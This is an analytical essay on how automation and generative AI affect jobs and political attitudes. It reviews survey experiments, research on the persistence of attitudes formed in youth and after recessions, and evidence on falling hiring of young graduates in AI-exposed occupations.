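Chaudoin and Mangini doubt that ignorance is the main explanation. In their theory, an American who wants the country to be self-sufficient objects to imports because they eliminate jobs and make the country depend on foreigners. Automation also eliminates jobs, but the United States is good at making the technology and exports it. The same person will therefore hesitate to restrict American robots and prefer to support the workers they harm. A politician seeking nationalist votes does better to attack imports, because these voters agree in opposing them.

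They tested the theory in the fall of 2020 with 3,154 Americans, who read about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. The article blamed automation developed by American companies, automation developed by companies in Europe and Asia, a move to other American states or a move abroad. Respondents then rated three policies from 0 to 100, and Chaudoin and Mangini calculated how much of each person's total support went to each policy. The averages below are for the October wave of the survey:

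| Cause of the layoffs | Limit automation | Tariffs on cars | Higher unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American automation | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign automation | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Move to another state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Move abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

Limits on automation received the smallest share of support from people who had just read that American automation had eliminated the workers' jobs. When the technology was foreign, that share was 2.3 points higher, with most of the increase coming from unemployment benefits. This fits the theory and is hard to explain by ignorance, since both groups had read that machines were the cause. The differences are small, though, and the results for tariffs are weaker. Under the theory, people should give tariffs a larger share when jobs move abroad than when they move to another state, but the difference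 was not significant.

Near the end of the survey, respondents had to pick the cause of the layoffs from a list of the four possibilities, and only 63% got it right. Some of the others were probably rushing, and their mistakes may have made the differences in the table smaller. But if more than a third of adults can't identify a cause they read about minutes earlier, most families probably don't have an accurate account of why a plant cut jobs over ten years.

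A later experiment also suggests that people direct their concerns about automation at targets other than technology. Americans have for years viewed technology favorably despite worrying about jobs. In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) argues that they deal with this conflict by supporting measures against groups they see as outsiders, because they believe these measures will improve wages and job prospects for domestic workers.

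*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found little support overall in Spain for slowing the adoption of technology at work. But people who were worried about technology did want to slow it down, and they weren't noticeably more supportive of compensation. This held in both a correlational analysis and an experiment. So at least some people do favor restricting technology once they see it as a threat. There may have been little hostility toward robots mainly because too few people saw them as a threat.

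### Why AI may be easier to blame

AI could change this, because it is much more visible than a welding robot. Most people never see the machines in a car plant, and few could name a company that makes them. In an Axios-Generation Lab poll, 61% of Americans aged 18 to 34 had used ChatGPT in the past month, 48% had used Gemini and 20% had used Claude (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). A young person who has watched ChatGPT write a report in seconds can easily imagine an employer using it instead of a junior analyst, and knows which company made it.

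Of the 1,075 people polled between 29 July and 4 August 2026, 27% believed they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This includes 3% who said it had happened to them and 24% who said it had happened to someone they knew. A further 61% said they knew nobody in that position.

The 27% is a poor measure of how common such losses are, because many people can know about the same layoff. Suppose 3% of people have lost a job to AI, and each respondent knows the work history of nine others. If the losses are spread at random, the chance that at least one of the nine has lost a job to AI is 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%, which matches the share in the poll. If each respondent knows the work history of 50 others, a true rate of about 0.5% would produce the same 24%.

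Even the 3%, about 32 respondents, may be too high because it relies on people's own judgment of why they lost their jobs. Talev notes that research suggests the share of jobs lost to AI is smaller than the poll implies. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, said young people were unhappy with the president, the economy and both parties, and said of AI that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause."

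This is almost the opposite of Gallego and Kurer's argument that technology escapes blame because it offers no human group to oppose. Both could be right. Because AI is not a human group, it may be a convenient explanation for a disappointing job search, since blaming it offends nobody and requires no action, but a poor target for a political campaign. Andrew Yang centered his 2020 presidential campaign on jobs lost to technology, and Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, note that it failed to win over voters broadly. But his campaign may have failed for other reasons, and it took place before ChatGPT existed.

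Employers have their own reasons to mention AI. A company that overhired or lost customers can make its layoffs sound like progress by attributing them to new technology. It may also escape some criticism, since people in the experiment by Chugunova and colleagues were more likely to see layoffs as inevitable when technology was the cause. The poll can't show how often companies do this.

Blaming AI for a lost job doesn't necessarily make a person hostile to it. In the same poll, 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. Some of them may blame AI for a friend's job loss and still use it every day. Antoniades and colleagues interpret the research up to the end of 2025 as showing no widespread anger at either AI or robots. They also warn that when experiments ask people to imagine losing a job to AI, the answers can depend heavily on the wording.

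### Errors in both directions

People sometimes blame automation for job losses it didn't cause, but research on robots mostly studies the opposite error, in which people fail to blame automation when it is responsible. This error would harden views on trade and immigration while leaving attitudes toward technology roughly unchanged, and it may be one reason robot adoption has helped the radical right in Western Europe. It might even make people more favorable to technology. A welder who believes Mexican competition closed his line could reasonably want his old employer to buy more robots and win the work back. His daughter, who heard the same explanation at home, may grow up wanting the same thing.

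If young people wrongly blamed AI for their setbacks, hostility toward it would spread to people it has never harmed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 100 have lost a job or a job opening to AI, and 40 of those blame it. If 10% of the other 900 blame AI for a setback that had another cause, that adds 90 people, and more than two thirds of those with a grievance against AI are mistaken. If they react like the worried Spaniards, they will want AI restricted, although restricting it wouldn't bring back a job lost to weak demand.

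The business graduate may wrongly blame immigrants, his degree or himself if software has replaced the junior posts he hoped for, or wrongly blame AI if firms have stopped hiring because of a recession. The Axios-Generation Lab question wouldn't show which mistake he had made, because it is about people who lost a job to AI and he never had a job.

Both errors weaken the link between household exposure and attitudes toward technology. If exposed families blame trade, their children may think about AI much as everyone else does. If young people in general blame AI, those from exposed and unexposed households may also give similar answers, because all of them are hostile to it. A study that only compared the two groups would find little difference in either case, even though young people in the second case would be far more willing to restrict AI.

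## How long attitudes formed in youth last

Someone who blames AI for a failed job search at 23 may think differently at 40. The fourth premise, that the change in young people's politics lasts, depends on how often such views change. Researchers have studied this mainly in people who reached adulthood during a recession. There seems to be no comparable research on people who reached adulthood while machines were taking over the jobs they wanted.

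### Fixed early, always open or gradually updated

Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2024), in *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, review research on how recessions, wars and other large events change people's views, and describe several rival theories. Under the impressionable-years hypothesis, people form their basic political attitudes in early adulthood, usually from about 18 to 25, and change them little afterwards. Under the lifelong-openness hypothesis, people reconsider their views as readily at 60 as at 20. In an intermediate version, openness declines slowly with age, partly because people accumulate friends who agree with them.

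Economists have added a theory of gradual updating, in which people expect the future to resemble what they have lived through and recent years count most. Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020), in *Investor experiences and financial market dynamics*, give a formula for it that follows earlier work by Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel. The weight a person puts on what happened k years ago is

w(k) = (age + 1 − k)^λ ÷ [1^λ + 2^λ + … + (age + 1)^λ]

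The number λ (lambda) sets how much more weight recent years get than earlier ones. If λ is 0, every year since birth counts equally, and if it is very large, only the current year counts. If λ is 1, the weights fall in a straight line back to birth. For a 25-year-old, the current year then gets 26 points, last year 25, and so on down to 1 for the year of birth, for a total of 351. The current year's weight is 26 ÷ 351, or 7.4%. For a 60-year-old, it is 61 ÷ 1,891, or 3.2%.

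| Weight on | At 25 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The current year | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| The year the person was 22 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| All the years from 18 to 25 | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| The latest eight years | 51.3% | 24.3% |

A bad year therefore affects the 25-year-old more than twice as much as the 60-year-old, but under this formula the effect mostly fades as the young person ages. By 60, the formative years count for less than the 13% they would get if every year of life had the same weight. Under the impressionable-years hypothesis, young people also react most strongly, but the effect lasts.

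Suppose the business graduate works in a shop at 22 and 23 because software has taken over the junior posts, then finds an office job in which AI helps him. His experience of AI scores −10 for each year in the shop, +5 for each year in the office job and 0 for each year before he turned 22. His attitude is the average of those scores, weighted differently for each theory. In the formative-years column, only the scores from ages 18 to 25 count.

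| Age | Fixed in the formative years | Gradual updating (λ = 1) | Latest year only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | −3.3 | −1.6 | −10 |
| 25 | −1.3 | −0.6 | +5 |
| 27 | −1.3 | +0.1 | +5 |
| 40 | −1.3 | +2.7 | +5 |

He has a grievance at 23 under all three theories, so a survey of 23-year-olds could not show which is right. He still has it at 40 only if his attitude became fixed in his formative years.

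The best evidence for gradual updating comes from research on investing. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel compared American households' investments with the stock and bond returns since the household head was born. People who had lived through better stock returns were more willing to buy stocks. They calculated from their estimates that the 2008 crash should lower the share of 30-year-olds who own stocks by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20%, and the share of 60-year-olds by about 3 points. As the 30-year-olds aged, the crash's weight in their experience would shrink from 6.7% to 3.8% at age 40 and 1.7% at 60.

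Unemployment, which is closer to what automation does to a household, also has lasting effects. *Scarred Consumption* (Malmendier and Shen, 2019) found that Americans who had lived through higher unemployment were more pessimistic about their finances and spent less, even compared with people of similar income and wealth. A one-standard-deviation increase in the unemployment they had experienced was associated with 1.6% less total spending. Their pessimism was apparently unjustified, since their later incomes were no lower. Younger people reacted more strongly here too.

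### Separating age, period and cohort

A cohort effect is a difference shared by people born in the same years that stays with them as they age. It's easy to confuse with an age effect, which people grow into or out of, and with a period effect, which changes everyone's views at the same time. The fourth premise requires something like a cohort effect. If 25-year-olds dislike AI because they are looking for their first job, they may stop disliking it as they get older, and the next group of 25-year-olds may start.

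More survey data can't solve this problem, because birth year always equals survey year minus age. Imagine that surveys in 2030 and 2040 find these shares of people in favor of restricting AI:

| | Aged 25 | Aged 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 survey | 50% (born 2005) | 45% (born 1995) |
| 2040 survey | 60% (born 2015) | 55% (born 2005) |

Three explanations fit the figures equally well. In the first, birth year makes no difference, support falls by 5 points with every ten years of age, and the whole country becomes 10 points more supportive between the surveys. In the second, age makes no difference, people born ten years later are 5 points more supportive all their lives, and the whole country becomes 5 points more supportive between the surveys. In the third, the country as a whole doesn't change, people born ten years later are 10 points more supportive, and support rises by 5 points with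 every ten years of age.

The same adjustment works for any steady trend. A researcher can add some amount per year to the age effect and the cohort effect, subtract it from the period effect, and get the same predictions. A third survey in 2050 would not separate these effects, because age equals survey year minus birth year in every survey. Researchers can detect a sudden break statistically, such as people born from 2003 to 2006 differing from those born just before and just after. To divide a steady trend among the three effects, they need an assumption from outside the data.

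The crudest way to separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year is to assume that one of them is zero, or that two neighboring cohorts don't differ, but the answer then depends on the assumption. Malmendier and Nagel avoid this by replacing birth year with a measured experience, the investment returns a person has lived through. Those returns keep changing as a cohort gets older, so the analysis can adjust for both age and survey year. Other researchers compare people born in the same year who grew up in different places.

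Comparing places misses any effect common to the whole country, which is as much a drawback for studying AI as it was for studying Chinese imports. Chatbots reached 20-year-olds across the United States at almost the same time, so a comparison between American regions could show whether young people in places with more exposed jobs came to differ from the rest, but not whether the whole cohort had changed.

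### When party loyalties form

The classic evidence for the formative years comes from Krosnick and Alwin (1989). According to Giuliano and Spilimbergo, the study used two panels of American adults, each interviewed three times over four years: 1,132 people from 1956 to 1960 and 1,320 from 1972 to 1976. People aged 18 to 25 changed their political preferences most, and older groups were noticeably more stable.

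This result is less informative than its reputation suggests. The age groups were small, and the analysis left out anyone under 18, didn't adjust for other differences between the groups, and couldn't separate the effects of age from those of cohort. Above all, the result shows that young adults change their minds often, but not that any particular event permanently changes their attitudes.

Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2023) come closer to that question. They model a person's presidential vote as the cumulative effect of political events, using presidents' approval ratings to measure how those events went. Events from a voter's teens and early twenties have the most weight. The model concerns which party people vote for, a choice American voters face in much the same form every four years.

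People also remember public events from their youth best. Giuliano and Spilimbergo describe a 1985 survey in which Schuman and Scott asked 1,140 Americans to name important events or changes of the past fifty years. Those who named the Second World War had most often been 16 to 24 at the time, and those who named Vietnam had most often been 15 to 27. Advances in communication and transportation were also common answers, so people do think of technology as part of history. But people can remember a technology from their youth without having a lasting opinion of it. For example, someone can vividly remember the family's first computer and have no view on how the government should regulate software.

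### The recession study that did not hold up

For years, the standard reference on recessions in youth was Giuliano and Spilimbergo's *Growing Up in a Recession* (2014), which compared people from different American regions. Two people born in 1962 grew up with the same presidents and the same wars. If only one of them lived in a region that had a deep recession when they were 18 to 25, a lasting difference found across many such pairs probably comes from the recession. The paper also used a survey that followed the high school class of 1972 and international data from 37 countries.

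Researchers reported that people who experienced a recession in their youth believed more in luck than in effort and wanted more government redistribution. *Growing up in a Recession*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that these people had less confidence in public institutions and tended to keep such beliefs for life. These findings would have been good evidence for the fourth premise, that attitudes formed in youth last.

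The Review of Economic Studies (2023) retracted the article in January 2023. According to the retraction notice, the findings cannot be replicated, probably because of an accidental coding error, and the original code and data are no longer available. The 2014 results on redistribution, trust and persistence therefore can't count as evidence, though many later studies cite them.

Giuliano and Spilimbergo then repeated the research with more years and more countries. They again compared people by the region where they had lived at 16, and found that a recession in youth left a lasting difference. But this time, in a reversal of the earlier result, Americans who had been through one were more likely to vote for a right-leaning party and less supportive of redistribution. The effect on political preferences was about 50% larger than the effect of being unemployed at the time of the survey. The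 sensitive period included some years of adolescence, which fits the German finding that a parent's unemployment affected teenagers most.

The published version of Giuliano and Spilimbergo's review (2025) concludes that shocks in young adulthood have stronger and longer-lasting effects, and that economic shocks generally move people to the right. The evidence for the two conclusions only partly overlaps. Several of the studies that found a move to the right compare votes before and after a financial crisis without looking at voters' ages, so they can't show whether young people kept their new views for longer.

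One study in the review, by Abramitzky and colleagues, does compare age groups over time. It examined the financial crisis that hit Israel's kibbutzim, communities with collective ownership, between 1989 and 1996. Members of the worst-affected kibbutzim moved to the right in national elections. The change was similar at all ages at first, but it persisted only among the younger cohorts, as one would expect if people fix their attitudes early. The election data run to 2019, long enough to show whether the change lasted.

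### Left or right

Even after the retraction, researchers disagree about the direction in which a recession in youth shifts people's attitudes. Bietenbeck and Thiemann (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession*, used the same two survey programs as the retracted article, one American and one international. They reproduced its result for questions that directly measure support for redistribution, but other outcomes were less clear. They found similar results in newer survey years and the same pattern in a third survey program.

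Two teams studied much the same data and reached opposite conclusions about redistribution. This may be because they defined recessions differently or included different questions and years. Until someone works out why, it is safest to treat the effect of recessions on attitudes toward redistribution as unknown.

Other parts of the conflict are easier to resolve, because a person can want more redistribution and still vote for the right. Columbia Business School describes research in which Americans who grew up in harder economic times were more hostile to immigrants. The school's explanation is that these people support help for the poor, but mainly for their own group. A party that promises generous pensions and fewer immigrants would suit them, and several radical-right parties in Europe offer roughly that. *Recession experiences during early adulthood shape prosocial attitudes later in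 life* (Bietenbeck, Sunde and Thiemann, 2025) reports a compatible pattern in 74 countries, where people who had lived through a recession in early adulthood scored lower on a measure of altruism, trust and willingness to return favors.

Social background may also affect which way attitudes shift. Teso and Carreri (2021), in *Economic Recessions and Congressional Preferences for Redistribution*, found that members of the US Congress who had experienced a recession in early adulthood took more conservative positions on redistribution, even compared with colleagues from their own party. The difference was about 0.15 standard deviations. Teso and Carreri suggest that politicians react differently from voters because they come from more privileged families. If so, the same recession could reduce support for redistribution among young people from privileged families and increase it among those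 from working-class families.

The effect of an economic crisis also depends on who is in power. *The cumulative effects of economic growth on political and economic attitudes* (Titelman and Prieto, 2026) cites research in which a crisis under a center-left government pushed voters toward the center-right, while a crisis under a center-right government pushed them toward the far right. Voters would then move right on average, but for reasons that have little to do with their views on markets or the state.

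Titelman and Prieto analyzed nearly 700,000 survey responses from 18 Latin American countries. People who had lived through more years of unusually high growth placed themselves further to the right, but years of unusually low growth had no clear effect on their position. Low-growth years did leave people less secure about their income and more likely to say that a few powerful groups run the country for their own benefit. Because this discontent did not move people consistently left or right, the party that gained from it would presumably depend on which one addressed it.

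UCLA Anderson Review's *When the Economy Goes South, Political Opinions Veer Right* reports that the 77 papers in Giuliano and Spilimbergo's review contain no agreed explanation for why recessions move people to the right. Without one, nobody can say whether automation would have the same effect. If recessions do this because people fear competing with immigrants for scarce jobs, software that removes jobs might do it too. If voters are instead punishing whichever party was in office, the effect of automation will vary from country to country.

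### Small effects, people who move and later events

Some of the lasting effects are very small. In research by Cotofan and colleagues that Giuliano and Spilimbergo describe as showing a substantial effect, a drop of one log point in regional income during youth raised hostility to immigrants by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. A log point is a fall of 63%, however, which no American region has suffered in modern times. If incomes had been 10% lower, the change would have been about 0.04 points. In Latin America, each extra boom moved people 0.065 points along an eleven-point scale. (Titelman and Prieto's text puts the effect of two booms at 1.5 points, but their estimates imply 0.13.)

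A small average effect can include a large effect on a few people. Most residents of a region in recession keep their jobs. If 5% of young people lose work and each moves one point on an attitude scale, while the other 95% don't move, the average changes by only 0.05. Regional studies are therefore weak evidence of how strongly exposure affects the households that experience it.

Migration is less of a problem here than for the county election results, because Giuliano and Spilimbergo use the region where people lived at 16, even if they later moved. Someone who left at 18, just before a recession there, still counts as having lived through it, but this kind of error usually makes an effect look smaller. Each region covers several states, so the results don't measure the effect of a plant closing in a single town.

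The most serious objection is that later events overwrite earlier ones. *Growth experiences and trust in government* (2025) combines eleven opinion surveys with 3.3 million respondents in 166 countries. People who had lived through higher economic growth trusted their governments more, but recent growth had the largest effect, and growth in their formative years had no detectable effect. Titelman and Prieto found that booms and slumps before the age of 25 had no stronger effect on left-right position than later ones, even when they weighted distant years as heavily as recent ones. They found a similar result across 104 countries.

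These null results are limited because Titelman and Prieto's estimates for different ages are too imprecise to show that youth matters less than later life, and because national growth figures are a poor measure of what any one young person experienced. Titelman and Prieto also cite research by Yotam Margalit in which opinions on policy changed during a recession and largely reverted once growth resumed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the kibbutz study, because the kibbutz crisis lasted seven years and undermined the economic system its members lived by, whereas an ordinary recession ends and leaves most institutions as they were.

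### Why opinions of a technology may be easier to change

The fourth premise is more plausible for loyalty to a party or a political system than for attitudes toward technology. A party keeps its name and many of its supporters for decades, and voters have a reason to repeat their earlier choice at every election. For political systems, *Early adulthood economic experiences and the formation of democratic support* cites evidence that people who live under a type of regime early in life support it more later on. Trust in the current government seems to be different, since it follows recent performance.

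An opinion of AI is probably more like trust in a government, because people keep getting new evidence about how well both work. Malmendier and Nagel's results also suggest that people learn quite narrowly from experience. Poor stock returns discouraged people from investing in stocks but not bonds, and poor bond returns didn't discourage them from investing in stocks. By the same logic, a graduate who resents the software that checks invoices may not object to software that reads his mother's medical scans.

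The weighting formula is also harder to apply to technology because technology itself changes. In the model by Malmendier and colleagues, investors try to estimate an average dividend that never changes, so an observation from thirty years ago is as informative as one from last week, even if people give it less weight. But to the welder's daughter at fourteen, a robot was a machine that took over her father's production line. At fifty, she may think first of the one that helps him out of bed. Some of the old resentment could carry over if she sees both as robots, but the old experience may not count at all if she sees them as different things.

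A grievance against AI might outlast the experience that caused it if it leads people to avoid the technology. In the model, everyone sees a stock's dividends whether or not they own it, but people who refuse to use AI miss any good experiences they might have had with it, so their opinion could stay the same for years. Refusing is easier for a retired person than for a graduate whose employer expects them to use AI.

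A party could also take up the grievance. If one party campaigned for limits on AI and its opponent against them, a 23-year-old might choose a side because of a lost job opening and stay loyal to it long after the job had stopped mattering. His view of AI would then last about as long as his attachment to the party.

There is no direct evidence on how long a grievance against AI lasts, and too little research to say how long even the political effects of trade shocks last. If the graduate finds good work within a few years, his resentment is more likely to fade than to last. If he doesn't, it could last a long time under any of the theories, because each year without good work would give him another reason for it.

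## Whom AI exposes and how exposure affects political preferences

A business graduate's chances of finding good work within a few years depend on what AI does to office jobs. Robots and Chinese imports mainly took work from established factory workers, but AI exposes different households. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) reproduces a ranking of occupations by how many of their tasks AI can perform. The twenty most exposed include psychologists, lawyers, financial branch managers and university teachers, while the twenty least exposed include bricklayers, roofers, machine operators and structural metal workers.

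ISE's *How exposed are graduate jobs to AI* reports that exposure to AI rises with the skill a job requires, whereas exposure to automation in the 1990s and 2000s fell with skill. Social Europe's *Europe’s Graduate Glut Collides With The AI Disruption* cites Anthropic research in which workers with postgraduate degrees were nearly four times as common in highly exposed occupations as in unexposed ones. In the American data that Bloom and Makridis used, Democrats worked in more exposed occupations than Republicans. A political reaction to AI may therefore start among different voters than the reaction to imports did.

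High exposure can also help one member of a family and hurt another. The graduate's father runs an insurance department, and AI can do much of the work in both his job and the junior post his son wanted. The software cuts the department's costs and may earn the father a bonus, but it leaves his son without a way to enter the industry. German factory workers also kept their jobs when robots arrived, but they lost some wages.

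### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the 2023 benchmark by Eloundou and colleagues. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers in 2026 than if they had grown as fast as the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025.

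Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job loss. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and 4% in the most exposed group. Firms also did not start dismissing more young people. Young workers' rate of leaving exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did elsewhere, and the gap came from hiring, as in the business graduate's case.

The two most exposed groups provided about 57% of the age group's jobs in 2022, so the problem affects far more than a few occupations. Growth in less exposed work nearly made up for the loss, so total employment at those ages fell by only 1.9%. Some people who would have started in offices presumably took shop jobs instead, as the graduate did.

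Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these figures as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The next table, which shows why, compares employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. It uses firms with records going back to 2018 and adjusts for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjustment | Ages 22–25 | Ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|
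| None | −17.9 points | +3.1 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | +2.5 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | +2.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 0.0 |
| All three | −8.0 | +0.8 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap for young workers, and the remaining difference is no longer statistically significant. If the market for new graduates got worse for reasons unrelated to AI, exposed occupations would do badly because they employ so many graduates. But AI may also hurt graduates because of what they learned, since colleges teach the kind of written-down knowledge that language models reproduce best. In that case the adjustment removes part of the real effect, just as controlling for hostility to immigrants can hide an effect of imports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the view that AI is a cause.

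Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. AI probably explains some of the 19%, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

French employers have also become less willing to hire young people. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations where AI can easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring in office jobs at 28%. However, fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that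 reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Young people looking for a permanent contract are therefore worse off, though those who already have one may be safer than before.

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It notes an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies that have other causes.

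Canadian evidence suggests a smaller role for AI. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. Some of the trends began before AI was widely available, and they could not separate its effect from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports a similar conclusion from a newer Statistics Canada study in November 2026. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployment risk had risen since 2019 for people in highly exposed occupations. Those who lost their jobs had more trouble finding new ones, but layoffs had not become more frequent. Because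 the rise is measured from 2019, AI may not be the main cause.

### How the same tool can help one worker and replace another

Suppose an insurance company has ten junior clerks who each check 100 claims a week, and AI raises that to 150. If the company still has 1,000 claims a week, it needs only seven clerks. If lower prices bring in enough customers to raise the number of claims to 1,500, it needs all ten, and at 2,000 it needs fourteen. Whether the same software helps or replaces clerks depends on how much the number of claims grows.

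AI often helps inexperienced workers most, but *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) points out that firms may then be able to maintain or even expand output with fewer new hires. Clerks who stay may well like the software, while those who never got an offer have no experience of it at work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this difference in data on Claude conversations, which Anthropic classifies by whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of use in which Claude did the task. Use in which Claude helped was not linked to such losses among young workers, and it was associated with employment growth about 2.4 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49.

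They suggest that AI can easily replace knowledge people learn from textbooks and written procedures, but complements what they learn from practice. A new graduate has plenty of textbook knowledge but little practical knowledge, while the father has both after decades in insurance.

A standard exposure score is high for an occupation in which AI does much of the work, whether that makes its workers more valuable or unnecessary. Scores based on people's current jobs also leave out people who never got into these occupations. These two limitations probably explain much of the disagreement in research on AI and politics.

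### People who expect AI to help them

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) found that people in Western Europe whose occupations were more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall argues that exposed workers tend to expect AI to raise their incomes without making their jobs correspondingly less secure, so they see less need for redistribution.

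This is nearly the opposite of what Anelli and colleagues found for industrial robots, which increased support for the radical right. The results are compatible if robots mostly threatened the people exposed to them and AI mostly helps the people who currently hold exposed jobs. Occupation alone can't prove this, because some people in exposed jobs, such as bank managers, already had reasons to oppose redistribution before ChatGPT. Lall's case is stronger because it combines survey data with an original experiment. Even so, a finding about people's occupations is a poor guide to the views of graduates who can't enter the occupation they trained for.

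An earlier British experiment, reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), gave people direct experience of the technology. In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts. Everyone was asked to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two texts with opposing arguments and answer questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

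ChatGPT users felt no more at risk of losing their jobs to technology or to someone better at using it. They also became more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to want the government to limit it. The researchers had expected users to become more worried about their jobs and more negative about AI. The change in users' views of AI is one of the few results in this research that concerns attitudes toward technology itself, and it goes against the idea that contact with AI makes people want to restrict it.

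Yet the users also placed themselves further left and were more supportive of progressive social policy. Haslberger and colleagues think they were worried about other people's jobs rather than their own. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not preregister it, so it needs a new test. In the published version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia emphasize support for policies that help people into work, rather than the move to the left. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) gives job guarantees and retraining as examples of these policies.

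This result doesn't directly contradict Lall's, because people can want retraining for others without wanting higher taxes on the rich. The experiment also lasted about half an hour, while Lall's respondents might have been in their occupations for years. And people who already had ChatGPT accounts in mid-2023 were early adopters, with more reason than most to think they would benefit from AI.

### Places where AI creates jobs

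In American elections, the left gained from a different kind of exposure, demand for workers with AI skills. Antoniades and colleagues measured this demand using millions of job advertisements and compared counties' votes in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. A one-standard-deviation increase in demand raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points, with increases of about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. It also made a county 6.4 points more likely to switch to the Democrats.

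The paper offers two explanations for the additional support for Joe Biden. Moderate voters may have rewarded the president's party for a better local economy, or AI jobs may have attracted educated workers who already leaned left. Survey data support the first explanation, since the additional support came mainly from moderates, who also reported less unemployment and a better economy.

Because the Democrats held the presidency in 2024, these results can't show whether voters were rewarding the left or the incumbent party, or how much of each. The 2028 election will be a better test. If AI jobs are still growing and voters mainly reward incumbents, Republicans should benefit, except where the votes of newly arrived graduates outweigh this effect.

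The estimate is also suspiciously large. A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share of vacancies is roughly one more AI job per thousand vacancies. In a county with 5,000 vacancies and 100,000 voters, that would mean five more AI job advertisements and 3,400 more Democratic votes. Five vacancies can't have changed that many votes directly, and Antoniades and colleagues treat them as a sign of wider economic growth. They adjust for robots, imports, the pandemic and other local conditions, but places that were about to do well for other reasons may also have advertised more AI jobs.

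### Graduates whose job prospects get worse

Gaetano Inglese, a doctoral researcher at the London School of Economics, comes closest to studying people like the business graduate. Inglese argues that graduates have learned to expect effort at university to be rewarded, and that when AI reduces demand for the jobs their degrees lead to, they conclude that the system is unfair and turn away from mainstream parties. This resembles Kurer and van Staalduinen's argument about status discordance, except that graduates' expectations can fall before their careers have gone wrong.

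Inglese measures exposure by field of study, so the measure can include people who haven't found a job in their field. For each person, Inglese takes the probability that someone with their degree and gender will enter each of 373 occupations, multiplies it by the occupation's AI score and by the change in its job vacancies, and adds up the results. The exposure of each of the 18 fields is the average of these totals among people with degrees in that field.

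In a simplified example, half of business graduates go into office administration, with an AI score of 0.8, and half into sales management, with a score of 0.4. If vacancies fall by 20% in administration and rise by 5% in sales management, the result for the business degree is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−20) + 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = −7. Suppose 90% of nursing graduates become nurses, with a score of 0.2 and vacancies up 5%, and the rest go into administration. The result for the nursing degree is 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.8 × (−20) = −0.7. Both degrees have lost value, but the business degree has lost ten times as much.

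The 2025 version of the research used 2017–2024 data from the British Election Study, which interviews many of the same people repeatedly. Inglese followed people who were in education before December 2022 and compared how the views of those in more and less exposed fields changed after the release of ChatGPT. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure under three AI scores. Asterisks mark statistically significant estimates.

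| Outcome | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for redistribution (five-point scale) | +0.026 | +0.004 | +0.022* |
| Belief that ordinary people don't get their fair share (five-point scale) | +0.005 | −0.017 | +0.011 |
| Left-right position (0 is left, 10 is right) | −0.043 | +0.004 | −0.025 |
| Intention to vote Labour | −1.2 points | +1.0 points* | +0.3 points |
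| Intention to vote for Reform UK, a radical-right party | −0.05 points | −0.2 points | −0.3 points |

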